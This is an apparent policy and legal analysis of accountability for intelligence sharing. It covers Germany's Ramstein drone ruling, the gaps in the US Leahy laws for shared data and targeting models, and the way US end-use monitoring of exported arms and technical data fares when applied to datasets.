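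### The Ramstein judgment

Humanitarian law has no court where victims can sue, so claims like these often end up in national courts. The most important recent case concerned a satellite relay station at the US air base in Ramstein, Germany. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, recount that in 2010 and 2011 the US air force told Germany's defence ministry that it planned to build the station, partly to control armed drones abroad. Germany raised no objection. In August 2012 an American drone strike killed relatives of two Yemeni men in the men's home village. The men sued Germany in 2014, relying on the right to life in the German constitution, and asked the courts to make the government stop the United States from using the base for strikes in Yemen.

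The plaintiffs lost in Cologne and won in part on appeal in Münster in 2019. The Münster judges found "factual indications" that earlier strikes involving Ramstein had been unlawful, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). They ordered the German government to make sure the United States used the base only in line with international law. The government appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned the order in 2020.

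On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against the two men, but it accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad from a third state. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) describes this as the first time the court had done so. As Frau and Brunner explain, the court held that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, but that individuals cannot enforce it. The mandate becomes an enforceable duty if the case has a sufficient connection to German public authority, meaning a specific contribution of some weight, and if there is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life.

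Isolated violations don't meet that standard. Past violations can be evidence of a future danger, but they don't prove it by themselves. Claimants need weighty indications, which may come from international courts or human rights organisations. In assessing the danger, judges must also give considerable weight to the German government's view of the law, as long as that view is tenable.

The claim failed because the court saw no serious danger of systematic violations. In the court's view, the American position on who may be attacked and how much harm to bystanders is permissible was tenable, and American practice stayed within it. The court's view of the relay is less clear. Frau and Brunner read the judgment as treating the relay as a sufficient connection to Germany, while osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court left Germany's responsibility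 open.

Verfassungsblog called the judgment a missed chance to give the new duty practical force. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the plaintiffs, told the Associated Press that individual protection "remains a theoretical possibility without practical consequences" (*Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen*).

The threshold is probably lower when a German agency itself sends the intelligence. Frau and Brunner distinguish between the state's duty to protect people from third parties and the older rule that the state's own acts must not infringe rights. The court's 2020 ruling on the BND fell under the older rule and requires a documented check before every transfer.

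In February 2026 the court turned away a Palestinian man's complaint about German exports of tank parts to Israel. *Discretion Without Limits* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by two lawyers at ECCHR, which also backed this case, reports that the judges counted Israeli assurances among the safeguards they found sufficient. The lawyers object that those assurances had clearly failed to prevent violations. If their account is right, an ally's promise can help a government in court even when there is good reason to doubt that promise.

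### One strike, three kinds of shared data

Suppose an ally bombs an apartment building at night to kill one fighter, and its commander knows that sixty civilians are asleep inside. The attack is unlawful because the expected harm to them is excessive. A provider's intelligence could have contributed to the attack in several ways.

In the simplest case, the provider sends the fighter's name, his address and the hours when he is at home. The ally hits the building because of that message, so the provider's contribution is clear. The officials' expectations are also fairly easy to show, since the ally can do little with such a message except arrest the man or attack him. They may have expected a raid or a small missile. But if they knew that the building was full and that the ally would use a heavy bomb, they were close to practically certain that other people would be killed. Believing the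 attack was lawful would not excuse them, because Article 16 requires knowledge of the facts, not of the law.

Suppose the provider sends a live feed of 200,000 intercepted calls a day. The ally's software uses them to score people, and one call raises the fighter's score enough for an analyst to look at him. Nobody on the provider's side listened to that call. Only the ally's records could show whether the call made a difference, so a claimant would do better to argue that the feed as a whole was the assistance. The provider's officials would not need to have foreseen this particular strike, since Milanovic thinks knowing the general type of violation is enough. But they could truthfully say that they expected the ally to use most of the feed lawfully. Practical certainty would therefore be very hard to prove, and the claim would probably depend on a risk test under Common Article 1.

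In the last version, the provider sent 10,000 labelled drone images of vehicles five years before the strike, for a border surveillance project. The ally later combined them with a million others and trained a model on them. The model matched a van outside the building to one that fighters had used, and that match led to the strike. It might well have made the same match without the provider's images. In theory the ally could test this by retraining the model without them, but a claimant could not. The officials who sent the images also had no reason to expect the strike, since the war had not begun and the model may not have existed. If the provider learns about the model later and does nothing, Article 16 still does not apply, because inaction is not assistance. It would be obliged to object only under the ICRC's broad reading of Common Article 1.

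### Does a known pattern of misuse restore the link?

One reply is that a provider can't plead uncertainty once an ally's abuses are well known. Milanovic, Michael Schmitt and Ryan Goodman made this argument about the 2025 US strikes on suspected drug boats, in Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*. After 20 strikes and an open promise of more, they wrote, no state that passed on a boat's location could claim ignorance, and assurances would be unlikely to reduce its legal risk enough. This seems right for the message with the fighter's address. If the ally has repeatedly flattened occupied buildings to kill one man, the provider's officials can no longer say they expected a raid.

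The argument only partly works for the live feed. If the ally often strikes unlawfully and relies on the feed every day, the feed will almost certainly contribute to at least one unlawful strike. That near-certainty could satisfy even Article 16's knowledge requirement. But a claimant whose family died in one building would still have to show that the feed contributed to the strike on that building.

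A pattern of violations is also harder to prove in a war. The United States announced its boat strikes, and Just Security found no armed conflict that could justify them. In a war, whether a strike is lawful often depends on what the commander knew and how many civilian deaths he expected, and an ally that keeps those records secret can dispute every case. The Ramstein claimants faced a similar problem because they had to show systematic violations, and the court accepted a contested American reading of the law because it was tenable.

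The reply mostly fails for the old images, since what officials learn this year cannot change what they knew five years ago. It would apply to new images that the provider sent for the same model, but the provider could still argue that these made no measurable difference to any strike. A use restriction would avoid that difficulty. If the provider had banned training in writing before it sent the images, the ally would have broken its promise as soon as it trained the model, whether or not anyone could connect the images to the building.

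## Do the Leahy laws cover shared intelligence?

The Leahy laws, as they stand, hardly cover shared intelligence. These two US statutes bar assistance to foreign security units credibly linked to gross violations of human rights, even if a unit used none of that assistance in the abuse. Eleven senators reminded Secretary of State Marco Rubio of this in a letter that Senator Van Hollen's office (2025) published that November. The same approach would suit intelligence, because holding a provider responsible under international law usually requires connecting its intelligence to a particular strike, and that connection is hard to prove.

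### Two statutes

Congress first attached such a condition, sponsored by Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, to counter-narcotics aid in 1997 and extended it to other foreign aid the next year. A 1974 law already prohibited security assistance to any country whose government showed a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. But the Congressional Research Service, in *“Leahy Law” Human Rights Provisions and Security Assistance* (2014), found that the government had rarely if ever invoked it. Cutting off a whole country damages the entire relationship, whereas Leahy's version lets officials refuse aid to one battalion and keep working with the rest of the army.

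The State Department's law, which has no waiver, covers assistance under the two main statutes on foreign aid and arms exports. If the secretary of state has credible information that a unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, the unit gets none of this assistance until the secretary tells Congress that the unit's government "is taking effective steps" to bring those responsible to justice.

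The Defense Department's law covers "any training, equipment, or other assistance" that the Pentagon pays for, though until 2014 it covered only training. Aid can resume once the foreign government has taken all necessary corrective steps, and the law has exceptions for disaster relief and for humanitarian or national security emergencies. The secretary of defense can also waive the ban on aid in "extraordinary circumstances" after consulting the secretary of state, and must report to Congress within 15 days of using an exception or a waiver.

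According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), officials mainly look for four kinds of gross violation: torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance, and rape under official authority. A mistaken air strike does not fit this list well. If software misreads an intercept and a squadron bombs the wrong house, reviewers may well decide that the deaths were an error, not an extrajudicial killing. But officials do review some strikes. *Classified US Report Finds Backlog* (Hudson, 2025) lists the killing of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024 among the Gaza incidents that US officials had not yet decided.

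### From the embassy to a decision

When a US embassy wants to send a foreign platoon commander on a training course, its staff submit his name and unit, because the law requires them to vet both. They run consular, political, security and human rights checks and judge whether any damaging information is credible. In most cases, staff in Washington then review the case further. The State Department also handles vetting for Pentagon programmes, and since 2022 outsiders have been able to report abuses through its online gateway.

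Reviewers need credible information about a violation, not proof that would stand up in court. Congress made this clear in 2011 by changing "credible evidence" to "credible information". Later spending laws, up to fiscal year 2024, defined the term for the State Department as information that "supports a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred". They also instructed officials not to dismiss a source solely because it had criticised US policy.

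The reviewers can approve the case, reject it, or suspend it while they check further. The system cancels any case still unresolved after 30 days. When they reject a unit for a gross violation, the embassy tells the unit's government and urges it to pursue the people responsible. A unit can become eligible again through remediation, which for State Department aid means the "effective steps" towards justice. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that neither law defined how much a government had to do.

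### How often units fail

In fiscal year 2024 the State Department completed 227,571 vetting cases, up from about 160,000 in 2012, and approved almost 98 percent of them. NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*, which summarises the department's report to Congress, reports 96 rejections for gross violations of human rights, or about one case in 2,400. Reviewers suspended another 1,383 cases for further human rights checks.

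A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers miss abuses, or that embassies know which units would fail and don't propose them, in which case the law is working before vetting begins. The public record is too incomplete to show which. Keith and Uppal (2025), of the advocacy group Human Rights First, counted 113 units that the State Department had publicly named as barred, while former officials say thousands are ineligible. When they wrote, the department's most recent list covered 2022. Part of the gap comes from suspensions, which the department doesn't have to disclose even to Congress. The Pentagon doesn't have to name the units it refuses.

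The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that nobody had systematically studied whether the laws change how recipients behave, and no later study appears to exist. Keith and Uppal describe one case in which a Salvadoran police unit with documented extrajudicial killings in 2017 reportedly kept its US assistance until El Salvador disbanded it in 2018. Several of its officers moved to a new unit, which later received US support too. Supporters of the laws would argue that keeping the United States away from abusive forces is worthwhile even if those forces don't improve.

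The department has since reorganised its vetting system and cut staff. Just Security reported that a 2025 reorganisation plan split up the office responsible for human rights vetting and divided its work between a new sanctions and reports office and a compliance office under the department's foreign aid leadership. On 11 July 2025 the department cut more than 1,300 employees, according to Maureen Meyer of WOLA, a human rights organisation that works on Latin America. It is unclear how many of them did vetting.

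The administration has also drawn criticism for military aid to Cameroon's Rapid Intervention Battalion. By October 2026 it had agreed to send about $35 million in aid, including armoured personnel carriers, according to Raw Story's *‘Grotesque’ Trump deal arms foreign unit accused of torturing people to death* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation. If the State Department or Pentagon is paying, the battalion should have had to pass vetting. It isn't clear which funds the administration used or whether the battalion was vetted and passed.

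### Equipment that goes to a ministry

Ordinary Leahy vetting needs a named recipient. Much military aid has none at delivery, because the United States gives the equipment to a defence ministry, which decides later who gets it. Officials call this untraceable assistance. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Leahy Vetting Processes in Select Countries* (2024) says vetting can't come before delivery of such aid because the recipients aren't yet known.

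*Closing a Leahy Law Loophole* (2023), by the Center for Civilians in Conflict with the Project on Middle East Democracy, put untraceable military financing for Egypt and Israel alone at $4.6 billion. Historically, the State Department had not vetted the units that received this money.

Congress responded in 2022 by amending the "duty to inform" provision of the State Department's Leahy law, with full effect from the end of that year. Before the United States sends untraceable aid, the recipient government must promise in writing to keep it from any unit that the secretary of state identifies as barred. The secretary must regularly give that government and several congressional committees a list of those units. By February 2023 the department had published agreements with twelve countries, including Israel, Ukraine and Jordan. Some dated from 2021, because Congress had first put similar terms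 into annual spending bills.

Officials then needed a way to decide which units belonged on the lists. *Human Rights* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the working groups, called Leahy vetting forums, that the department has developed since 2021 for Israel, Ukraine, Egypt and Jordan. A forum reviews reports of abuse and what the country's government has done about them, and considers whether a unit should lose its eligibility. By February 2025 the United States had barred eleven units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel.

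The recipient still has to apply the list itself. The Center for Civilians in Conflict warned that the agreements would have little or no effect unless the department regularly sent the lists, and asked for a way to check that governments complied.

### The forum for Israel

The Israeli forum's procedure is the most controversial part of the system. Josh Paul, a former State Department official, told Hudson that in ordinary vetting one official's objection is enough to withhold aid. The Israeli forum must reach a consensus that a gross violation occurred, so one official's objection can prevent a ban. Its members include the US embassy in Jerusalem and the department's Near Eastern bureau, both of which often take Israel's side inside the government. The forum consults Israel about the incident, and the secretary of state must personally approve any finding against a unit.

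Charles Blaha, who used to direct the office that oversaw vetting, said his office handled about 200,000 cases a year and he never saw one go above his own level, according to Truthout. He was comparing Israel's treatment with other countries'. In *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"*, Blaha (2026) called the arrangement a breach of the law. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Blaha and Paul had helped lead the effort behind a lawsuit against the department.

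In individual cases, the government has said that Israel dealt with the abuse. In 2024, after press reports about the delay, the department ruled on five Israeli units and found that all the violators had been held to account, which left every unit eligible. One case concerned Omar Assad, a 78-year-old American who died in 2022 after Israeli soldiers bound and gagged him at a checkpoint in the West Bank. No soldier faced criminal penalties. The Biden administration said it was satisfied with Israel's measures and noted that the men had left the military. The department relied on an Israeli claim in keeping the soldiers' battalion, Netzah Yehuda, eligible. In Just Security's *The State Department's Wrong Decision to Exempt IDF Unit*, Blaha objected that there was no sign the embassy had independently checked that claim.

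The administration also argued more generally that the war prevented firm findings. In May 2024 the department found it reasonable to conclude that Israel had used US weapons in violation of humanitarian law, but said it could not be certain. This argument concerned arms transfers, and it is weaker under the Leahy laws, which require only credible information about a unit.

Most aid to Israel is untraceable, which is a reasonable argument for some special procedure, but it doesn't explain the consensus rule or the secretary's personal approval. The United States has also barred units in three other countries that receive untraceable aid.

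The department's inspector general found in 2025 that Israeli units had committed "many hundreds" of potential violations in Gaza, which would take "multiple years" to review. Lawfare later obtained a State Department report that put the backlog at more than twelve years (McBrien 2026, *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*). The senators who wrote to Rubio asked him to use one process for every country and to say what staff he needed. The department did not respond to Hudson's request for comment on the inspector general's findings.

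### Why intelligence mostly falls outside

Whether the Leahy laws apply depends on how the support is funded. If an agency other than the Pentagon provides support under some other law, neither statute applies. The clearest gap is support from the Central Intelligence Agency. ProPublica's *Why Congress Can’t Stop the CIA*, from December 2022, examined the agency's work with the Zero Units, Afghan commando forces accused of abuses. The Leahy laws did not restrict that support. A source familiar with the programme said CIA officers had to follow the same rules of combat as American soldiers, but that requirement does not cover what their partners did before or afterwards.

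The Federation of American Scientists' *Leahy Laws Bar Military Aid to Human Rights Violators* reached the same conclusion in 2014 about CIA covert action in general. The State Department's Leahy law, as it stood that year, required officials to ask the CIA for information about abusive units. The agency's information could therefore lead to a unit losing its State Department aid while the agency remained free to support that unit.

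The National Security Agency is a harder case because it belongs to the Defense Department. The Pentagon's law covers "other assistance", and a lawyer could argue that a daily feed of intercepts is assistance in the ordinary sense. The executive branch has not accepted this in any public case. It reads "assistance" under the laws as help paid for with appropriated funds, which leaves out weapons a partner buys with its own money. It also treats some kinds of Pentagon support as outside the law. The NSA spends money to collect intelligence, but it would collect most of it anyway and just sends the partner a copy, so officials can say they spent nothing on the partner.

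Congress has taken small steps in this direction. For fiscal year 2021 it added human rights requirements to two programmes through which US special operations forces support foreign partners in counterterrorism and irregular warfare, but it did not say that the Leahy law applied to them. The two intelligence committees, which mostly meet in secret and have small staffs, oversee the CIA's own partners. Congressional officials told ProPublica that these committees were poorly equipped to follow paramilitary operations abroad, and one staff member called the gap "huge and intentional".

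### Could Congress extend the laws?

In 2022 Leahy asked President Biden to apply the same standard, "as a matter of policy", to every foreign force that works with any US agency, including the CIA. A policy would avoid a constitutional fight, but the next president could drop it. Leahy also said an amendment to cover certain counterterrorism operations was being prepared. As of January 2025, the laws still did not cover aid the CIA gave under its own authorities.

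A statute would conflict with the presidential claim, which Finucane described to McBrien, to exclusive authority over classified information. When Congress orders an unclassified report in the annual defence bill, the executive may already refuse, arguing that only the president decides what becomes public. A law forbidding the NSA to send intercepts to a particular foreign unit would intrude much further on the authority the president claims.

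The objection has some merit. Deciding which secrets to give an ally is close to the president's core work in diplomacy and war, and a public ban could reveal what the United States knows about a unit and how it found out. But the Leahy laws already address the second problem by letting the secretary of state withhold a barred unit's name from the public for security reasons and give it to congressional committees with a justification. And if Reuters is right that US law requires assurances before agencies share intelligence, Congress already sets at least one condition on sharing it.

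Congress could also impose its condition through spending, by refusing to fund any intelligence feed that serves a barred unit. A president's lawyers would probably argue that this controls the information indirectly. Congress could win that argument more easily if the rule required only certain terms for sharing and left the president free to choose what to share and with whom.

The 2022 amendment offers a model for bulk feeds of intercepts. Like a shipment of trucks to a ministry, a bulk feed goes to a central body, and the United States doesn't know who will end up using it. A version for data would require the recipient to promise in writing, before any bulk feed began, that barred units would not receive the data or act on anything derived from it.

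The comparison has limits because a ministry can give the same data to every unit at once, which it can't do with a truck. To keep data from a barred unit, the recipient would need to control and log each unit's access. Those controls would also have to extend to any software that draws on the data, since a barred squadron could act on the software's recommendations without opening an intercept. The promise also applies only to units on the list. Israel agreed in 2021 to keep untraceable US aid from barred units, but no Israeli unit was on the list as of early 2025, so the promise had not yet required Israel to withhold anything.

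### Three units and one model

Suppose an ally's border police record phone numbers at checkpoints and pass them to an intelligence unit. The unit combines them with American intercepts to train a model that scores people as suspected militants. The model gives a schoolteacher a high score, so an air squadron bombs the house where he sleeps, killing him and his family.

Leahy vetting applies to whoever is about to receive US assistance. If American aid pays for a squadron's bombs, officials vet the squadron. Witnesses can describe a strike, and investigators may be able to establish who flew the aircraft. But the squadron's commander will say that he relied on another unit's intelligence, and a reviewer could reasonably conclude that he committed no gross violation of human rights. If the ally bought the bombs with its own money, nobody vets the squadron.

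If the Pentagon trains the border police, reviewers check the police. They might find reports of beatings at checkpoints and cancel the training. They probably wouldn't find anything about the bombed house, because few people outside the ally's government would know that the phone numbers went into a model. The numbers would also stay in the model after the police training stopped.

The intelligence unit did the most to cause the deaths. Its engineers chose the data, decided who counted as a known militant, and judged the model accurate enough to use. But the only American help it receives is intercepts, so it probably is not vetted. Even if the Pentagon also sent it computers, a search for abuses would probably find nothing, since its staff have never arrested or shot anyone. End-use monitoring would not make up for this, because it checks the custody of exported equipment.

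A ban on any one unit would also be easy to evade. The air force could give the next target to another squadron, which would act on the same scores. The ally could move the engineers and the model to a new unit, much as the Salvadoran police officers moved.

A rule that vetted the system would apply to the model wherever it was used. The ally would first have to declare which version of the system it uses, which units supply data to it, and which units act on its output. Reviewers would then need to know which strikes followed its recommendations. The ally holds those records, so the rule could presume that any strike by a listed unit involved the system unless the ally showed otherwise. This would preserve the main advantage of the Leahy laws, which is that no outsider has to prove what caused a particular death.

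The standard would also have to change, because software can't torture anyone or intend a murder. The trigger would have to be either gross violations by the people who used the system or a pattern of errors that they ignored. A single wrong strike would be too strict a test, since every method of choosing targets leads to some wrong strikes. Reviewers would need to compare the system's mistakes with those that analysts make without it. The remedy would differ too, since prosecuting an engineer would not correct a bad model. The ally would have to withdraw the model, fix the data and let someone independent test the new version. The old version's record would have to carry over to the new one, or the ally could clear it with a day of retraining.

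Such a rule could easily become too broad to use. If an entire army relies on one system, a ban on intelligence for every unit connected to it comes close to a ban on the whole country, like the 1974 law that the US government rarely if ever invoked. The rule could also stop warnings of attacks on the ally's own civilians. Officials would be more likely to apply a ban that stopped only bulk feeds to the system and let analysts keep sending written warnings.

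## What does end-use monitoring of exported arms check?

In end-use monitoring, officials of the exporting state check where its weapons or technology are and how the recipient keeps or uses them. This happens after the transfer, unlike Leahy vetting, which takes place before a foreign unit receives anything. Arms exports are among the few transfers between allies that carry detailed conditions and have inspectors to check them. The United States exports more arms than any other country, and its auditors publish reports on how well the inspections work, so the American system is the obvious one to study before designing inspections for shared data.

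The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to run end-use monitoring that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients keep to American terms on the arms' use, transfer and security. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the US government sells or gives to other governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers arms that companies sell abroad under licence.

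### Golden Sentry

The Pentagon's arms sales agency, DSCA, manages Golden Sentry, but military staff at US embassies do most of the inspecting. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, the chapter of its manual that sets the rules, puts most weapons under routine monitoring. Embassy staff must record at least one observation every quarter, usually while visiting a base for some other reason. Auditors for GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) watched embassy staff look at American helicopters in maintenance and then fill in a form saying they had found no violation. Routine monitoring does sometimes work, as when an official in one country noticed markings on American vehicles which suggested that the army had passed them to an unauthorised unit.

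Sensitive items get enhanced monitoring. American inspectors certify the recipient's storage site before delivery, and the US military sends DSCA each item's serial number for a central database. Every year embassy staff assess the site's security and compare the serial numbers there with the database. Missile containers carry seals, and one official told GAO that he examined the missile itself whenever he found a broken seal. The recipient must also report each missile it fires, so that the inventory stays accurate.

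DSCA also sends its own teams, on a two-year plan. Ninety days before a visit, the team confirms which items it wants to see, and the embassy arranges access with the recipient. DSCA's director can also order a focused assessment of particular weapons at particular places if intelligence or other reports indicate that a partner is breaking the terms.

DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), a memorandum from May, tells officials how to decide which weapons need enhanced monitoring. They must consider whether an unauthorised transfer would expose critical American technology, compromise encryption, or put a portable weapon such as a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile in the hands of terrorists. Civilians appear in the criteria only as possible targets of those terrorists. Harm that the authorised recipient might do is not a criterion, so an ordinary heavy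 bomb would probably rank low however many people it could kill.

### Blue Lantern

For commercial sales, the State Department keeps a watch list of about 295,000 names and compares it with the parties on licence applications. A match can lead to a check before the department grants the licence, before the goods ship, or after they arrive. Officials try to confirm that the buyer exists, ordered the goods, received them and stores them safely. Ambassadors can assign visits to the military staff who handle Golden Sentry.

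In fiscal year 2025 the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 a year earlier, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 percent of them unfavourable, down from over a third the year before, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. Officials choose many cases from a watch list, so these rates probably overstate the problem among buyers in general.

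The most common reason for a bad rating, in 55 cases, was that the foreign party refused to cooperate. In 29 cases, officials had damaging information about the party or thought it unreliable. In 20, they could not confirm the order or the delivery, in 9 they could not confirm that the party existed, and in 5 they found no secure storage. Unlawful attacks were not among the leading reasons. After a bad result, the department can deny the licence, remove the party from it, add a name to the watch list, or refer the case to its compliance office.

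### What the auditors found in Ukraine and Israel

Russia's invasion in February 2022 closed the US embassy in Kyiv, and American staff could inventory almost nothing for months. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive items sent to Ukraine. A year later, the share of items with overdue inventories had fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent, even though Ukraine held 81 percent more items.

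Much of that improvement came from letting Ukraine count its own stocks. DSCA changed its manual in December 2022 so that recipients in a war zone could scan barcodes and send in the results. The Defense Department inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) still found no inventory data for 30 percent of the American-made items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine. The Pentagon and the State Department had never agreed who should tell the embassy offices about those transfers.

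DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) was published in December 2025 with parts redacted. According to Noury (2025), in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, the Pentagon's records covered 69 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring before the war and 44 percent in November 2024. Officials also said they had been unable to track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces were already using much of the equipment.

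The auditors blamed travel restrictions, the fighting and a shortage of staff for the gaps in monitoring, and faulted the Pentagon commands that should have noticed them. They worried that adversaries might obtain American technology. As The Jerusalem Post noted, the auditors also stressed that incomplete monitoring does not imply that Israel misused anything. But complete monitoring would not have shown proper use either, because a bomb that Israel reported as dropped would have been correctly accounted for regardless of what it hit.

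Counting is useful only if somebody acts on the result, and this was the weakest part of the system that GAO found. In February 2025 DSCA's tracker listed 158 suspected violations, most of them from 2019 onwards. The State Department, which decides whether a violation has occurred, had reported three to Congress since 2019. It had 53 open cases, 23 of them more than three years old. In one case from 2022, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the tracker. The case was closed in 2024, and the official responsible told the auditors that he had not investigated it.

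The auditors also picked twelve incidents involving twelve countries. While these were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries. A Pentagon official said that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices, for fear of disrupting the relationship. After one unauthorised transfer, however, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

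### Do inspectors ask how a weapon was used?

US officials mostly don't check how recipients use exported American weapons, although the terms of sale would let them. Recipients agree to use the weapons only for their intended purpose, to let US officials observe that use, and to give those officials the information they need. Sales agreements must also give the United States the right to verify credible reports of unauthorised use.

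State Department and Pentagon officials told GAO that neither programme is meant to monitor how recipients use their weapons. Golden Sentry visits check that recipients still have the weapons and keep them secure. State Department officials added that using weapons in a way that harms civilians would not necessarily be "misuse by the approved recipient". Between 2017 and 2021, officials did not investigate any allegations that forces in Honduras or El Salvador had misused equipment from the Pentagon, including reports that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American rifles. In 2022, GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry can give reasonable assurance about how weapons are used. The Pentagon agreed, and in September 2024 it was still working with the State Department on a study.

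Part of the difficulty is how the act defines an authorised purpose. Its list includes internal security and legitimate self-defence but does not mention human rights. A country defending itself could bomb an apartment building, cause civilian deaths far out of proportion to the target, and still argue that it had used the bomb for self-defence. The strike would violate international humanitarian law but might not violate the purpose clause.

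Some weapons, such as white phosphorus and cluster munitions, come with extra restrictions. Embassy staff should know how a partner uses these weapons and report signs that it is breaking the restrictions. But the government has to write the restrictions down first. When DSCA reported that a partner might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, the State Department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits. It told the embassy to get the requirements clarified. An intelligence provider that sends data "for counter-terrorism" and later objects to a targeting model would have much the same problem.

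### Two attempts to add the question

The Biden administration tried to make end-use monitoring cover civilian harm in two ways. The first was the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance, which took effect in August 2023. It resulted from a 2022 GAO finding that the State Department needed guidance for investigating signs that Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates had misused American weapons in the war in Yemen. State Department analysts first decide whether an incident more likely than not involved both civilian harm and an American weapon in the hands of an authorised government. If so, they assess whether the incident broke the law or an agreement, and then draw up an action plan.

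The department expected to finish each case in two months. By 4 April 2025 it had received 634 reports, mostly about the war in Gaza, and GAO found that it had completed none in that time. It had closed 54 at the first stage because civilian harm or the use of an American weapon seemed unlikely. Another 571 were still at that stage, and analysts had not started on 473 of them. The remaining nine had moved to later stages.

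Officials estimated that each case takes about 100 hours. In December 2024 the equivalent of five full-time staff worked on the cases, so all 571 would take roughly six years. Only US government personnel could submit reports. Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian deaths in war, had counted more than 8,000 incidents in the same conflict. GAO recommended creating a way to receive allegations from outside the government, but the department replied that this would be impractical.

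The second attempt, National Security Memorandum 20 of February 2024, required the State Department to obtain written assurances from governments that received certain American-funded weapons. The governments had to promise to follow international humanitarian law and not to arbitrarily obstruct American-backed humanitarian aid. Seven countries the department considered to be in active conflict had until late March to give these assurances.

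In its May 2024 report to Congress, the department accepted all seven assurances as credible, including Israel's. It also questioned Israel's compliance with humanitarian law and noted that Israel had not shared complete information to verify whether it had used American weapons in the specific incidents under question. The department therefore had grounds to doubt Israel's assurance but could not check it without Israel's records. No arms transfer was paused. By the time the Trump administration rescinded the memorandum on 21 February 2025, the department had judged 66 of 67 assurances credible and was still reviewing the last.

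The 2018 version of the broader US policy on arms transfers barred a transfer if the government had "actual knowledge" that the recipient would use the arms for war crimes. In 2023 President Biden lowered the threshold to "more likely than not", which is close to the risk test that Milanovic would accept for serious violations. The State Department created no new procedures to apply the lower threshold, and the change stopped no transfers. The Trump administration restored the 2018 policy in March 2025.

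Defenders of these efforts could say a year or two was too short a trial. The guidance also created the first official process that began with a civilian's death and traced it back to the weapon, and nine cases passed its first stage. But both the memorandum and the policy depended on the president who issued them, and neither provided the staff or access to records needed for checking.

### Technical data and software

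The State Department's rules on military exports treat technical data, such as the drawings for a missile part, much as they treat the missile. A company needs approval to send the data or military software abroad, and showing the data to a foreign engineer counts as an export even if no file changes hands. The licence can limit who receives the material, where, and for what work.

According to DoD OIG, the recipient must get the State Department's written consent before it gives American technical data to anyone else or changes the data's end use. This is the third-party rule, backed by a licensing office and legal penalties. A foreign manufacturer that builds parts from American drawings generally needs American approval to sell the parts to a third country, so the provider's terms also cover what the recipient makes from the data. The Canada–Japan treaty applies the same idea to new information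 that contractors generate from shared secrets, and a provider could apply it to model weights.

The Commerce Department licenses exports of goods and software with both civilian and military uses. Some of its rules depend on who the user is. An exporter may need a licence to sell an otherwise uncontrolled product to a military user in certain countries, including China and Russia, and stricter rules cover their military intelligence services. It is easier to identify a buyer than to track how the buyer uses a program. But these rules are aimed at rivals and place no special limit on an allied army's targeting unit.

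Commerce Department OIG (2026), a May audit, found that the department's export control bureau had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and had not documented its process. Inspectors did not submit their evidence to supervisors for review, and an unfavourable check did not always produce an investigative lead.

Blue Lantern covers technical data as well as weapons, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report*. An inspector can confirm that the company receiving technical drawings exists, has a contract for the work and keeps the drawings on a secure server. If an engineer has copied them to a server in another building, the inspector will probably miss the copy. Intelligence that one government agency hands to another normally falls outside these licensing systems.

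### A missile and a dataset

Suppose a provider gives an ally 200 anti-tank missiles and a hard drive with 200,000 labelled drone images of armoured vehicles. The ally promises to use both only to defend its border.

The missiles are easy to count because each has a serial number and can be in only one place. If the inspector finds 196 of the 200 and the ally has reported firing four, none are missing. The provider can also number the images and compute a digital fingerprint for each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can then confirm that the ally still holds the images it received, but not how many other copies exist. A cropped or resized copy no longer matches the original's fingerprint.

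The deeper difference is that images can be copied. An ally uses up its missiles as it fires them, and to get more it must buy them or build a factory. Its repeat purchases give the provider regular chances to ask questions. The ally can copy images in minutes at almost no cost and reuse them indefinitely, so it may never need to ask the provider for them again.

Inspectors of the missiles look for physical signs such as a broken seal, an empty rack or a container that weighs too little. A hard drive in a locked cabinet looks the same whether or not the ally has copied it. The useful evidence is in access logs, training records and other computers on the network, most of which the ally controls. Examining that evidence would take an engineer, while comparing serial numbers requires no special training.

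The difference between monitoring arms and monitoring intelligence is even greater after a strike. Investigators can often identify a missile's type, and sometimes its maker, from its fragments, so an analyst following the 2023 guidance could decide that an American weapon was probably involved. If the ally's software picked out the vehicle, the wreckage would not show whose images had trained the software. If the same guidance were applied to intelligence, most cases would not get past the first stage.

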